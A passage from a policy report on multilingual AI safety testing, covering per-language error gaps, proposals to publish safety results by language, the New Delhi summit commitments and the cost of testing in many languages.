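English speakers lose most from the rule, because the small models are more confident in English and pass on fewer questions. But speakers of the other languages still receive most of the wrong answers. Urdu speakers get 52 wrong answers in a hundred, compared with 39 for English speakers. Equal shares slightly widen this gap.

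The shares varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the shares for the most and least favoured languages differed by 30 points. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of test and model family, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

These models are all smaller than most of those in the Hausa study, so the results may not hold for a service that can use a frontier model. But the weakness of the rule suggests a simpler one, choosing the model by language. A service whose small model does badly in Hausa could send every Hausa question to the strongest model it has. If only a tenth of its questions are in Hausa, the other nine tenths can still go to the cheaper small model. This doesn't help a clinic without an internet connection, where small local models are most useful.

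### Testing every language before release

Any of these remedies can work in one language and fail in another, so developers need results for each language to know whether a remedy worked. Developers seldom publish such results. Lucas and colleagues note that it isn't even standard practice to list the languages a model supports.

One proposal is to test the same prompts in 20 to 25 languages, including at least two from each level of digital resources and a range of scripts and regions, and have fluent speakers review the answers. Developers would publish the gap between English and each other language, as well as the worst gap. The model's documentation would have to state in which languages it misses the required standard. The tests would count answers that break a safety policy and refusals of harmless requests. They would also need to measure correctness to catch failures such as a confident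 wrong answer about tuberculosis.

The idea has support within the industry. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of giving one overall score. It also recommends checking automatic graders separately in each language. The brief concerns weapons and hacking, but its advice on reporting applies equally to health.

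In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should run some of the tests, because a company that chooses its own evaluators can avoid awkward questions. They also point out that a health test translated from English may leave out what Indian patients ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West. They cite Samiksha as a better approach. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who knew which terms people use and how long people want the answers to be.

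### What companies promised in New Delhi

A group of companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India’s AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Indian company Sarvam AI.

Under one of the two commitments, companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing in under-represented languages, with "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Bhatia and colleagues welcome this commitment as the first of its kind and describe it as a nonbinding requirement to test models in many languages. The reported terms set no minimum standard and don't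 oblige anyone to publish results by language, so a company could keep the commitment by helping to build a Hausa test without releasing its own model's score.

Since then, Anthropic has published scores by language, but Google DeepMind's September safety results and OpenAI's health results for GPT-6 Astra combine all languages. The Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promises to track whether companies keep their summit commitments, but tracking can't require companies to do more than they committed to. Lucas and colleagues therefore want regulators to require safety results by language for widely used systems.

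### The cost of testing

Testing every model in every language would be difficult. The world has some 7,000 languages, each test needs people who speak the language fluently and know the subject, and developers release new models every few months.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing languages in tiers rather than testing all 7,000 in full, with thorough tests for languages that have many speakers or carry particular risks, basic tests for others, and a minimum safety check for the rest. Lucas and colleagues similarly have a sample of 20 to 25 languages in mind. The drawback for patients is that ranking languages by number of speakers puts small languages last, and models often do worst in those.

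The grading itself is affordable for a large company. Suppose that two people each read 300 answers in each of 25 languages, enough to detect a harm rate of about 1%, and spend five minutes on every answer:

25 × 300 × 2 × 5 minutes = 1,250 hours

That is less than one person's working year. Writing the questions and recruiting the graders would add to it, and graders may be harder to find than to pay, since a developer needs two clinicians who read each language, such as Zulu or Burmese. Sharing tests would spread the work, and the Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes could bring together the native-speaking experts. The questions would need to be replaced regularly, since models may learn them once they leak.

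Small developers and volunteers who release open models can't afford even this. Yong and colleagues suggest that they at least include a disclaimer for any language in which a model has had no safety training. Their example is Llama 3, whose developers reported safety tests in eight languages. Other people then adapted it for Indonesian, which wasn't one of the eight. A disclaimer costs almost nothing, but it will help the tuberculosis patient only if the chatbot displays it in Hausa and the patient has someone else to ask.
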